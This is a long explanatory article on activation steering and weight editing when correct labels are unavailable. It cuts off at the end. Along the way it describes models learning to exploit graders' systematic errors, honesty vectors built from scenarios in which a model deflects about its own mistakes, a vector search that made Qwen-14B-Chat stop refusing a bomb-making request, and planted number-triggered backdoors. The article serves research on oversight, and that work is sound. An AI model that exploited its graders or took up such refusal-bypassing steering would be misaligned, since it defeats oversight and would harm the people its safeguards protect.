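# Model editing and activation steering when correct labels are missing

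## What does it mean to control a model when nobody has the correct answers?

Model editing and activation steering are two ways to change how a language model behaves without retraining it from the start. Model editing makes a small, permanent change to the numbers stored in the model. Steering leaves those numbers unchanged and adds something to the model's intermediate calculations while it runs. Researchers built and tested both methods mostly on problems where they knew what the model ought to output, such as the capital of a country or a politer reply. It is much less clear whether either method helps when nobody can say which output is correct, and developers increasingly want models to do such work, including research.

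### What there is to change

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which stack many layers of computation. For each token, the model holds a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer takes this list, *h*, computes an update, *f*(*h*), from it and the lists of earlier tokens, and outputs *h* + *f*(*h*). Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. An activation is the list at one layer for one token.

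The weights are the stored numbers that determine what *f* does. They stay the same for every input, whereas the activations change with each new text. A weight edit therefore changes the model itself, while a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the activations, changes only the runs in which a developer uses it.

Adding a list of numbers to a model's activations can have a sensible effect because activations have structure. Peter Hase, an AI researcher who has worked on model editing, described an early example in a podcast interview with Filan (*Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*). A Google team led by Been Kim ran pictures with and without stripes through a vision model, then fitted a simple classifier to the activations to tell the two apart. Strong enough models often have a direction, a line through the space of possible activations, along which pictures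 become more or less stripy. *UniSteer* (2026) lists later work that found directions in language models for properties such as truthfulness, refusal and sentiment.

Somebody had to sort the striped pictures from the plain ones, though. Anyone can do that, but sorting true from false answers to an open research question is much harder.

### Where labels come in

A model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Nobody has to judge anything, since the text supplies the next token, whether or not what the author wrote was true. Afterwards, in fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a smaller set of examples, typically prompts paired with the outputs they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, each output gets a numerical score (the reward), and training adjusts the weights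 to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from human raters, from another model that imitates those raters, or from an automatic check such as running a program against tests. In both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the label is a judgement from outside the model about which output is correct or better.

Activation steering may still need labels. *IDEEA* (2026), which proposes a training-free steering method, describes the usual procedure as starting from a set of conversations, each labelled +1 if it preserves a concept such as truthfulness or −1 if it violates it. "Training-free" here means that the weights stay fixed, not that the method works without labels.

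### How labels fail

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* describes how supervision goes wrong near the limits of human knowledge. Experts may agree that a question has a correct answer but disagree about what it is. Labels may cost too much to collect in quantity because each requires a specialist's time or a whole experiment. Overseers may also make systematic errors. Any of these problems can make an input a hard case, meaning one for which no reliable label is available.

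Systematic error is the most dangerous of these. Let R be the reward used in training, such as whether human graders accept an answer, and let R\* be the true reward, whether the answer is correct, which nobody can observe. If R differs from R\* only through random errors, they tend to cancel out over many examples. But suppose that people grading mathematical proofs accept almost anything long and confident. The difference R − R\* is then large for those proofs, and a capable model can learn to predict it. Training on R now favours long, confident proofs, including ones the model could have recognised as flawed. Anthropic compares this to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and can learn which answers earn good grades even while knowing that they are wrong. The problem gets worse as models become more capable, because a model must predict the graders' mistakes well to exploit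 them.

Hiring more graders does not help if they all make the same mistakes. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), five annotators labelled examples from a task at which pretrained models far outperform people. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set. A developer who judged the labels by their consistency would have trusted them.

Judging research proposals is a more ordinary task on which experts disagree and labels take effort to collect. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had ten AI safety researchers score 135 model-written proposals. Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. When they worked alone, their preferences between two proposals matched those of other researchers 53% of the time, where chance is 50%. Discussion by itself did not raise agreement,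 which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made after discussion and marked as strongly confident. The final benchmark further required a gap of at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The best model tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the experts preferred 60% of the time, and most other models were near chance.

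In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. More often, the researchers had different expectations about how AI systems and techniques would behave (23%) or weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently (21%), which more careful reading would not resolve. They also had little time, with 90 minutes to score fifteen proposals and an hour to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. One commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

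The gap between 60% and 77% is easy to overinterpret because both figures measure agreement with experts. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks where it disagreed with them. Baig and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth on the tasks that are hardest to verify. Their filters also kept the pairs in which a researcher was sure and saw a wide difference, so the benchmark covers the easier comparisons. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also writing in August 2026, point out, however, that public benchmarks already measure many safety failures, such as deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and susceptibility to jailbreaks. For those failures, a developer can make a change and check the score.

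### Editing assumes a known target

In a *Research Statement*, Hase contrasts model editing with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems whose work people can't fully check. Work on editing assumes that developers know what behaviour they want to instil, whereas in scalable oversight they struggle to specify that behaviour. In the interview with Filan, Hase played down the contrast as a convenient way to link two topics in a talk and "not a very deep connection".

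Model editing may be impossible on hard cases if it requires the correct answer. To correct a model's error about a capital city, a developer has to supply the right city, but nobody has the answer to an unsolved problem. A steering vector built from correct and incorrect answers to the hard questions themselves has the same limitation. Either method needs another source of supervision to be useful on hard cases.

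In the lecture *Scalable Reward Learning*, Hase divides the available approaches into those that improve people's ability to evaluate answers and those where developers hope the model will "just generalize correctly". Debate between models, with a human judge, is an example of the first kind. Steering and editing would have to be the second kind. A developer would build the intervention from cases people can judge and rely on its effect carrying over to cases they can't.

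### How much supervision is missing

"No labels" can describe different situations, the mildest being one where reliable labels exist for easy cases and are missing only for hard ones. For example, a developer might have answers to school science questions but not to open problems in the same science. Hase told Filan that an earlier line of work on extracting knowledge from models without any labels had seemed to overlook this, given how many datasets of true and false claims already exist. A steering vector is simple to build from the easy questions, but only experiments can show whether it helps on the hard ones.

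A developer may instead be able to describe the wanted property without having any answers. For honesty, the developer can give a model the same hard question twice, once with an instruction to answer honestly and once with an instruction to deceive, and compare the activations. The two runs form a contrast pair. This is still supervision, since the developer knows which instruction went with which run, but it concerns the property and doesn't require knowing the correct answer. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) uses a second network to produce a steering vector from a plain-language description. That network was first trained on many such descriptions, so anyone who uses it also relies on the supervision used in its training.

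In the most extreme case, the developer has only the model's own outputs and activations. Some methods search for a set of answers that fit together well according to the model. Others decompose activations into many candidate directions without specifying in advance what to look for. Sun and colleagues note that these decomposition methods don't guarantee that any particular vector works or that the collection covers the behaviour a developer cares about. Someone still has to choose a vector, and it is not obvious how to do that in hard cases.

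### Eliciting is different from teaching

With so little supervision, an intervention can succeed only if the model already has most of the knowledge or skill the task requires. Elicitation gets a model to use what it learned earlier, usually in pretraining, while teaching gives it something new. Hase suspects that elicitation explains much of why training on easy questions helps with hard ones. Hase told Filan that a few biology questions signal to the model that the task is to answer biology questions correctly, which it does using biology it had already learned.

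*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* demonstrates a hard limit of elicitation with a deliberately impossible task. The experimenters pretended to prefer poems that mention the sun, built pairs of poems in which only one did, and asked the model which poem was better without giving it any hint of the preference. Their method, which had worked on other tasks, did no better than guessing. The model surely had some representation of whether a poem mentions the sun, but nothing connected that property to the word "better".

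In its usual form, weight editing can add a new fact to a model only if someone already knows that fact, whereas steering usually does not require this knowledge. A steering vector is a single list of numbers added in the same way for every question, so it seems unlikely to contain separate answers to a thousand unsolved problems. If steering improves accuracy on such problems, the model could probably already compute the answers but was not giving them.

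Training is less limited by what a network already contains. Hase summarises theoretical work by Medvedev and colleagues (2025) on small two-layer networks. In this work, a student network can outperform the teacher that labels its data because the student's structure leads it to learn real features before noise. On this account, improvement from weak supervision depends partly on how a network learns.

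A model is honest when what it says agrees with what it represents as true, and accurate when what it says is correct. A model that learned an outdated figure and reports it is honest but wrong. A model that represents a proof as flawed but presents it as sound is dishonest, even if the proof turns out to be fine. Anthropic sees hope in this distinction because honest responses may share some structure that people could identify without knowing the right answers. Identifying it would address the problem of models that say what their evaluators like instead of what they represent as true. It would not help when a model is sincerely wrong, and on a hard enough question a fully honest model might only be able to say "I don't know".

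### Testing with withheld labels

Researchers can't score an intervention on questions without known answers, so they use questions with known answers and hide the answers at first. As Hase described the procedure to Filan, researchers divide a dataset into easy and hard questions and "pretend that you can't label the hard data". They build the intervention from the easy labels, or from no labels, and then use the hidden labels to score the model on the hard questions.

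A raw score means little without something to compare it to, so Hase and colleagues place it between two others. The floor is the model's score on hard questions with no supervision, and the ceiling is its score after supervision on hard questions with their true labels. The result is the share of the gap that the easy labels recover:

share recovered = (score with easy labels − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

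In an invented example with a floor of 50% and a ceiling of 80%, a score of 74% closes 24 of the 30 points between them, or 80% of the gap. A lower floor makes the same score look better. If the floor were 40%, a score of 74% would close 85% of the gap. In a similar set of experiments, OpenAI used the weak supervisor's own score as the floor. This can be lower than the pretrained model's score without any supervision, since pretrained models sometimes beat laypeople. For steering or editing, the natural floor is the unmodified model's score.

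The hidden labels must stay hidden until the end of the experiment. Anyone who steers a model must choose a layer and a steering strength, the number that multiplies the vector. Choosing the setting that scores best on the hard questions uses the labels that were supposed to be hidden. Hase raised a related worry with Filan about OpenAI's experiments, where stopping the training at the right moment seemed to matter. On a real hard case, nobody would have a score to use in deciding when to stop or how strongly to steer.

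Even a careful test of this kind uses hard questions that people have already answered, and those answers, or close relatives of them, may well be in the pretraining text. Filan asked in the interview whether success meant that models have a great deal of hidden knowledge or only that the tests don't resemble the real problem. Hase replied that it depends on the use. The results look promising for a very capable system that already has the skill, but are much less informative about a task that is new to everyone, including the model. The test also assumes that the hidden labels are correct. If the overseers make systematic errors, the researchers will score the intervention against R while believing that they have R\*.

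Tidy datasets hide other problems. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested prompting and probing methods, some with no labels and some with only easy labels, on datasets built to expose such problems. Every method performed worse on some datasets where another property stood out more strongly than truth in the model's activations. Imbalance between true and false examples sometimes reduced performance as well, and the methods were often overconfident on normative questions, which they could not be expected to settle. The paper concludes that earlier evaluations may have been too optimistic because their datasets were idealised. The researchers could see these failures only because they had the labels, and the paper warns that in a real deployment without labels, a method could fail without anyone noticing.

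## How does steering work, and what supervision does it still need?

Steering adds a vector to a model's activations, which takes only a few lines of code. Finding a useful vector takes more work and requires most of the supervision. Usually a developer collects contrast pairs, records the model's activations on them at one layer, and computes the direction that separates one half of each pair from the other. These steps don't require the answers to questions users will later ask, but a working vector also depends on choices that people normally make by checking the model's outputs.

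Researchers developed the procedure in 2023. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, needed only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on the words "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference while the model continued other texts. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, made answers more truthful by shifting the outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other tokens. *Representation Engineering* (2023) covered more concepts, including morality and emotion, and treated reading a concept from activations and controlling it as parts of one subject. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise and steered seven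 behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal.

### Building a steering vector

The first step is to create contrasting pairs. To find a direction for honesty, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) uses 50 scenarios in which a model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The prompts differ only in their closing line, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. The model writes a response under each prompt.

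Next, the developer records activations at one layer for both halves of each pair. A response has many tokens, so the developer must choose which ones to use. Herbster and colleagues average over the whole response. Panickssery and colleagues use multiple-choice questions followed by an answer letter, and record only the activation at that letter. One of their questions asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The two halves of the pair differ only in whether A or B follows the question.

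The simplest way to get a direction is to average the differences:

v = (1/N) Σ (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻)

Here N is the number of pairs, aᵢ⁺ is the activation for the half of pair i that shows the wanted property, and aᵢ⁻ is the activation for the other half. Whatever the two halves share, such as the topic of the question, cancels out. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this difference in means as widely used.

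The main alternative is to train a probe on the same activations and use its weights as the steering direction. Logistic regression gives each activation *a* a score, w · a + b, and converts the score into a probability that the activation came from, say, an honest response. Activations that score zero form the boundary between the two classes. The weights w are perpendicular to this boundary. *Genesis Steering* (2026) shows that moving an activation along w is therefore the shortest way to cross it.

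The two methods often produce similar directions. Herbster and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For compassion, it averaged 0.98 or 0.99 in two models. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama-3.3-70B but only 0.80 in Qwen3.6-27B, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

A direction that classifies well may still steer poorly. Li and colleagues tested several directions on an early Llama model, tuning the strength separately for each, and scored its answers for being both truthful and informative. The model scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe's weights, and 42.3% with the difference in means. A probe may pick up information in the activations that has little influence on what the model writes.

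The developer then fixes the vector's scale, usually by dividing it by its length. Herbster and colleagues multiply the resulting unit vector by the average distance between the two classes, so a steering strength of 1 moves an activation by that distance. Li and colleagues instead measure strength in standard deviations of the activations along the direction. A strength of 15 in one paper may therefore move an activation less than a strength of 4 in another.

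Finally, the developer chooses a layer and a strength, α, and changes each token's activation h while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A negative α steers in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues point out that, because the formula adds the same vector every time, a developer can also store the vector permanently in the model's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds to its output. This simple kind of steering is then a weight edit, though it needs no edit target.

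### A worked example

Suppose that a layer held only two numbers per token, and that a developer had two contrast pairs for honesty:

| Pair | Honest | Dishonest | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 5) | (4, −3) | (1, 8) |
| 2 | (7, 1) | (2, 1) | (5, 0) |

The average difference is v = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8). The projection ρ = h · u measures how far an activation h lies along the honesty direction. For (5, 5), ρ = 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. The other honest activation has ρ = 5, and the dishonest ones have 0 and 2, so the honest average is 6 and the dishonest average is 1.

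Now the model processes a new token with h = (3, −1), whose projection of 1 is typical of the dishonest examples. Steering with α = 1 moves h to (6, 3), which has a projection of 6. This changes only the position of h along u. Anything the model represents at right angles to u stays the same, which is why we can hope for few side effects.

Steering adds the same vector to a token whose activation already looked honest. It moves the activation (2, 6) to (5, 10), which raises the projection from 6 to 11, well beyond both honest examples. With α = 2, the projection would reach 16. Activations this far from what the model normally produces can make its text worse, so Panickssery and colleagues limited their steering strengths.

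### Moving only the tokens on the wrong side

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticises adding a constant vector because this doesn't account for how much of the behaviour is already present. With a constant vector, the amount of honesty after steering depends on the starting point as well as on α. Herbster and colleagues use the probe's boundary to decide whether to steer each token. If the boundary is at position m along u, they leave tokens with ρ ≥ m unchanged and move the others in one of two ways.

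Steering to a target projection moves every token below the boundary to the same place:

h′ = h + (s − ρ)u if ρ < m, where s = μ⁺ + ασ⁺

Here μ⁺ and σ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the honest projections, so α sets how far into or beyond the honest range the tokens land. Steering to a mirror projection reflects a token across the boundary:

h′ = h + 2α(m − ρ)u if ρ < m

With α = 1 this is an exact reflection, and a larger α overshoots it.

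In the worked example, μ⁺ is 6 and σ⁺ is 1, so with α = 1 the target is s = 7. For simplicity, we keep the same direction and put the boundary halfway between the two averages, at m = 3.5, though a trained logistic regression would set both the direction and the boundary. Each cell below gives an activation and its projection, separated by a semicolon.

| Token | Before steering | Constant vector | Target projection | Mirror projection |
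|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below the boundary | (3, −1); 1 | (6, 3); 6 | (6.6, 3.8); 7 | (6, 3); 6 |
| Just below it | (1, 3); 3 | (4, 7); 8 | (3.4, 6.2); 7 | (1.6, 3.8); 4 |
| Above it | (2, 6); 6 | (5, 10); 11 | (2, 6); 6 | (2, 6); 6 |

Both selective methods leave the last token unchanged, but a target projection moves the middle token by 4 and a mirror projection moves it by 1. This difference matters when the boundary is slightly off. In Llama-3.3-70B, Herbster and colleagues found that tokens from ordinary prompts unrelated to honesty often fell near or below the honesty boundary. Steering to a target projection needlessly moved those tokens a long way and made the model less capable, whereas mirror steering barely moved them.

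The strengths that worked best were far above 1. For honesty in the same model, they were 36 for the target method and 4 for the mirror method, each the highest value that Herbster and colleagues tried. Because σ⁺ comes from averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens, a target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average is less extreme than it sounds. The steered activations still ended up only about a third as far along the honesty direction as under a constant vector. Even so, the steered tokens did not simply join the honest cluster, though the two-dimensional picture might suggest that they did.

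Other selective methods make the decision differently. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) describes an earlier one, Householder pseudo-rotation, that reflects the activation across a boundary through the origin, which preserves its length. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025) treat when to steer and how to steer as separate problems. They vary the strength of an existing steering method across inputs and layers.

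All of these methods steer less when steering isn't needed, but they add a classifier that can be wrong. For example, the classifier might learn its boundary between honest and dishonest activations from code-review scenarios. If a model's activations on an unsolved research problem fall on the honest side of that boundary, the method won't steer, even if the answer is dishonest.

### Where supervision enters unnoticed

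Whoever builds the pairs decides what the vector represents. Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions. Each question has several answers labelled true or false, giving 5,918 question-and-answer pairs in total. They stress that avoiding such misconceptions is only one aspect of truth. *Painless Activation Steering* (2025) depends on an answer key even more directly. In one version, the positive prompts contain the correct answers to questions the model got wrong, and the negative prompts contain the model's wrong answers.

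Prompt pairs built from instructions need no answer key. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) asked the model for its thoughts on 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make it". Half the prompts began with an instruction, such as to play someone who is afraid of marriage. Earlier methods usually label each prompt only by whether it had the instruction. That label records what the developer asked for, but the instruction may fail to activate the concept on some prompts. Davarmanesh and colleagues therefore replace it with a graded label that measures the attention from the recorded token to the instruction. Neither kind of label requires human judgment. When the concept is honesty, the vector may also partly capture the difference between playing an honest character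 and playing a dishonest one.

Unintended differences between the halves of a pair can also enter the vector. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their activations by answer letter (A or B), but could separate them by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. If most of the sycophantic answers were under A, the vector would partly represent the letter A.

Researchers then choose the layer, tokens and strength, usually by trying many settings and keeping the one that scores best. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on 50 held-out questions. Li and colleagues ranked the attention heads by how accurately a probe on each one could tell true from false answers in a validation set, then tried different numbers of heads and different strengths. They had no theoretical argument for the best values and suggested that users find a strength by trial and error.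 Herbster and colleagues tested 19 combinations of method and strength at each of the 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, or 1,520 settings for each trait. They kept the settings with the highest trait scores among those whose text was at least 90% as coherent as the honest model's.

Whether steering appears to work can depend on which token a developer records and where they add the vector. Davarmanesh and colleagues built vectors for 512 concepts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, varying only which of four formatting tokens around the start of the model's reply they recorded. The share of fears, such as the fear of marriage, that they could steer ranged from 9% to 75% depending on the token. The token that did best on fears did worst on moods, at 73%, while another reached 99%. Herbster and colleagues' target method, with the same direction, layer and strength, scored 77 out of 100 for honesty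 when they steered both the prompt and the response, and 42 when they steered only the response. The unsteered model scored 24 under the instruction to deflect.

Someone without a way to score outputs could easily have picked the wrong token and concluded that fears can't be steered. Davarmanesh and colleagues partly solve this problem by choosing the token that attends most to the instruction. A developer can identify this token from the model's internals without scoring outputs. Choosing it raised the average success rate to 78%, compared with 61% for the best fixed token. But they know this rule works because they scored the results on 512 concepts that are easy to recognise in a text. A developer can also tune the settings on easy cases and then keep them fixed, as Li and colleagues did when they moved to other benchmarks. This keeps the test fair, but it doesn't show that the same settings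 are best on harder questions.

Evaluating a steered model's answers also requires a judge. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate open-ended answers from 1 to 10. Herbster and colleagues used GPT-oss-120B to rate compassion and honesty. To rate compassion, it needed only the user's message and the response, since anyone can recognise a dismissive reply. To rate honesty, it also needed a statement of what the model had actually done wrong, because a smooth denial and a true account can look equally sincere. Herbster and colleagues could supply this statement because the mistakes were part of their scenarios. No such statement exists for a model that may have sabotaged a real experiment. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) also notes that a vector's effect varies from one input to the next, so average scores can hide individual failures.

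Choosing the sign of a vector can also require labels. Some methods find a line along which honest and dishonest activations differ but don't identify which end is honest. When Li and colleagues tried contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels, they still used labels to pick the truthful end. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) has the same problem. Clark trains a small adjustable change to the model's weights on 800 pairs of prompts that differ in a word such as "honest" or "dishonest", and describes the choice of these two words as the only human input. But which setting makes the model more honest depends on the random initialization, so Clark checks afterwards on a small validation set. This check needs very few labels, which could probably come from easy cases, but using them assumes that the same end is honest on hard questions.

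### How much supervision each method needs

The table sorts the methods by what a developer needs to build the vector and lists what someone must still judge.

| What the developer has | Methods | What somebody still judges |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels on easy cases | Li and colleagues; Panickssery and colleagues; *Painless Activation Steering* | Which answers are true or show the behaviour; which settings score best |
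| A description of the property but no answers | Turner and colleagues; *Representation Engineering*; Davarmanesh and colleagues; Herbster and colleagues; Clark | How to word the contrast; which end of the direction is which, for some methods; which settings score best |
| Only the model's outputs and activations | Unsupervised steering vectors | Which of many vectors to keep |

*Representation Engineering* belongs in the middle row because the way it usually reads a concept doesn't require correct labels. In the template described by *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, the developer prompts the model to consider how much of a concept, such as truthfulness, a passage contains, and records the activation just before the model would answer. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which the differences between these activations vary most.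 A developer who has labels for which passages are true can instead train a probe on the same activations, which would move the method up a row.

Herbster and colleagues built their vector from instructions alone, but they chose the layer and strength using a judge with access to the correct answers. Counting only the labels used to build the vector would therefore understate how much supervision the method used.

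### Searching for vectors without contrast pairs

Unsupervised steering vectors, introduced in 2024, need neither pairs nor a named property. The developer picks a prompt, an early layer, a later layer and a fixed length R for the vector. An optimiser then searches for the vector v that, added at the early layer, changes the activations at the later layer as much as possible. In its simplest form, the search maximises

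Σₜ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², subject to ‖v‖ = R

where zₜ(v) is the activation of token t at the later layer with v added, and zₜ(0) is the same activation without it. Repeating the search from new random starting points, and requiring each new vector to be at right angles to the earlier ones, gives a collection of different vectors. The developer then adds each to the model and reads what comes out.

Language models tolerate noise well, and random vectors of the same length mostly just reword the output. A vector with an unusually large effect for its length therefore probably points in a direction that later layers use, which is a reason to expect more than gibberish from it. The vector changes nothing if its length, R, is too small and breaks the text if R is too large, so the developer finds the useful range by reading outputs.

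One search for steering vectors used a single arithmetic prompt whose format pushed a small model, Qwen-1.8B, to answer immediately. Of the 32 vectors, seven made the model reason step by step, and one of those raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%. The optimiser had neither the answers nor any hint that reasoning might help, so the vector must have elicited an ability the model already had.

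The same kind of search on a larger model, Qwen-14B-Chat, started from a request for bomb-making instructions, which the model normally refuses. Most of the 32 vectors only reworded the refusal. Two stopped the model from refusing, and two others made it answer as if the user were asking about Dungeons & Dragons or Minecraft. The Minecraft vector also damaged the model's knowledge of the game. The model gave wrong advice on taming a wolf with the vector added, though it could explain this correctly without the vector.

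A person has to choose among such vectors because the search measures only how much the activations change. A vector that produces careful reasoning and one that produces Minecraft advice can score equally well. In the arithmetic experiment, it was easy to tell which to keep because anyone can check a multiplication. On an unsolved problem, a developer might have 32 different, fluent answers and no score to rank them by. Choosing the most convincing one would bring back human error, much as training on flawed human grades does. The developer could instead select the vector using easy problems of the same kind, but that would require labels for those problems.

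Reading outputs also works better for blatant behaviour than for subtle errors. In another test, the experimenter first trained Qwen-1.8B to say it loved cheese or repeat that it hated the user whenever certain numbers appeared in an arithmetic question. The search used one ordinary question without those numbers, yet a few of every 100 vectors still brought out the planted behaviours. The experimenter also planted a subtler fault, in which certain numbers made the model mix up addition and multiplication in otherwise normal working. No vector revealed this fault, even after much manual tuning. Hard cases in practice are more like this one, because the output looks fine to a developer who can't check the arithmetic.

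## How does a weight edit work, and can it be written without knowing the answer?

The best-known weight edits replace one fact in a model with another. For example, a developer might decide that a model should place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, then compute a small change to one of its weight matrices that has this effect. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), on which many later methods build.

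### How a layer stores a fact

Besides its attention heads, each transformer layer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately. The MLP has two matrices. The first turns the token's activation into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron. The second turns that list into the update the MLP adds to the residual stream.

Meng and colleagues treat the second matrix, W, as a memory. The list of neuron activations is a key, *k*, and the output W*k* is the value stored under it. When a model processes the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject and the value carries the information stored about it. Attention in later layers then copies this information to the position where the model predicts the city.

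To change the fact, ROME looks for a new matrix that returns the wanted value v\* for the subject's key k\*, while changing the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The vector v\* − Wk\* is the gap between the wanted value and the current one. The matrix C, estimated from a sample of Wikipedia text, summarises the keys the layer usually receives, and C⁻¹ turns the edit away from directions in which those keys tend to be large. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. It responds to only one direction in the key and can only add multiples of one vector to the output.

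The developer gets k\* by running the model on short random texts that end with the subject and averaging the neuron activations at the subject's last token. The developer finds v\* with an optimiser, which replaces the MLP's output at that token with a trial vector and adjusts the vector until the model completes the sentence about the Space Needle with "Paris". The optimiser also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the subject as a tower.

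### A worked edit

Suppose keys and values each have two numbers, and W is the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged. The developer wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). If C is also the identity, the formula depends only on the key and the gap, (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1). The update has rows (−1, 0) and (1, 0), so W′ has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1).

| Key | Before the edit | After the edit | After an edit that protects (0.6, 0.8) |
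|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the edited key | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The key (0, 1) is at right angles to the edited key, so its value stays the same. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with the edited key by 0.6, so it receives 0.6 of the change and returns (0, 1.4). If this key belonged to another landmark in Seattle, the edit would also have altered the information the model stores about that landmark.

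### Protecting other knowledge

MEMIT, a successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It looks for a compromise between making the new edits and keeping everything else. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, write the standard objective for a series of edits as

minimise ‖ΔK₁ − E‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + ‖ΔK₀‖²

where Δ is the change to W. The columns of K₁ are the keys to edit, and E holds the gap for each. Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits and K₀ a sample of keys from ordinary text. The last two terms penalise any change to the values of those keys.

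AlphaEdit replaces the penalty on K₀ with a projection matrix P, chosen so that PK₀ = 0. If the developer applies ΔP instead of Δ, the protected keys return their old values whatever Δ is. The last column of the table shows this for the protected key (0.6, 0.8). The edit can now act only on the part of a key at right angles to the protected one, and the smallest such edit that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) gives a matrix with rows (0, 0.75) and (1, 0.25). As a result, (0, 1), which the original edit left alone, now returns (0.75, 0.25). Real layers have thousands of dimensions, so there is more room to confine the disturbance to directions where it does no harm.

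AlphaEdit also penalises large updates, so it doesn't reach v\* exactly. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) shows that, under a simplified model, the edit closes a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the gap, where ρ grows with the part of the key that survives the projection. In the worked example, ρ would be 0.64, so the edit would close only 39% of the gap. The value of ρ also varies widely between facts, and in zsRE, a standard dataset, the 95th percentile was almost 49 times the 5th.

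The projection P may matter less than its geometry suggests. Yang and colleagues found that AlphaEdit's default P for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model is almost the identity matrix, because it removes only a few dozen directions. Switching P off barely changed how well edits worked or how much they affected other facts, but changing the penalty on large updates had a large effect. When they made P remove more directions, edits affected other facts less but failed more often, because the removed directions also carried information that the edits needed.

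This protection needs no labels for the protected knowledge. Any ordinary text can supply K₀, because the aim is to keep the model's present behaviour, whether or not it is correct.

### The answer has to come first

The search for v\* works by raising the probability of an output that the developer supplies. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (2021), which trains a separate network to compute edits, calls this output the "edit label". Without it, the optimiser has no objective, so nobody can write a fact edit for a question whose answer is unknown.

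A developer could still supply a guess, and the edited model would probably adopt it. CounterFact, a common test set for these methods, uses deliberately false targets, such as the claim that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. The methods succeed on it, so they can write falsehoods into a model. If the overseers are wrong about a hard question, a weight edit copies their error into the model.

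Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested two other kinds of edit that could be made without knowing the right answer. Erasing a fact lowers the probability of the answer the model has stored. This only requires knowing that the stored answer is wrong, which people sometimes do without knowing the right one, as when a counterexample refutes a conjecture. The edit doesn't control what the model says instead, which may be another wrong answer. Amplifying a fact raises the probability of an answer the model already gives. Hase and colleagues did this with facts they knew to be true. A developer could do the same with the model's preferred answer to an open question, without any label, but this would only make the model more confident in that answer, whether or not it is right.

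### Edits that target behaviour

A developer who doesn't know the right answer may still be able to describe how the model should behave, and several kinds of weight edit start from such a description.

One is weight arithmetic. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) fine-tunes a model on a task and subtracts the original weights from the new ones. The result is a task vector, τ, which a developer can scale and add to the original weights θ to get θ + λτ. With λ = 1 this reproduces the fine-tuned model, and a negative λ moves the model away from the task. Fierro and Roger (2025) use two copies of a model, fine-tuned towards opposite behaviours, and add the difference between their weights:

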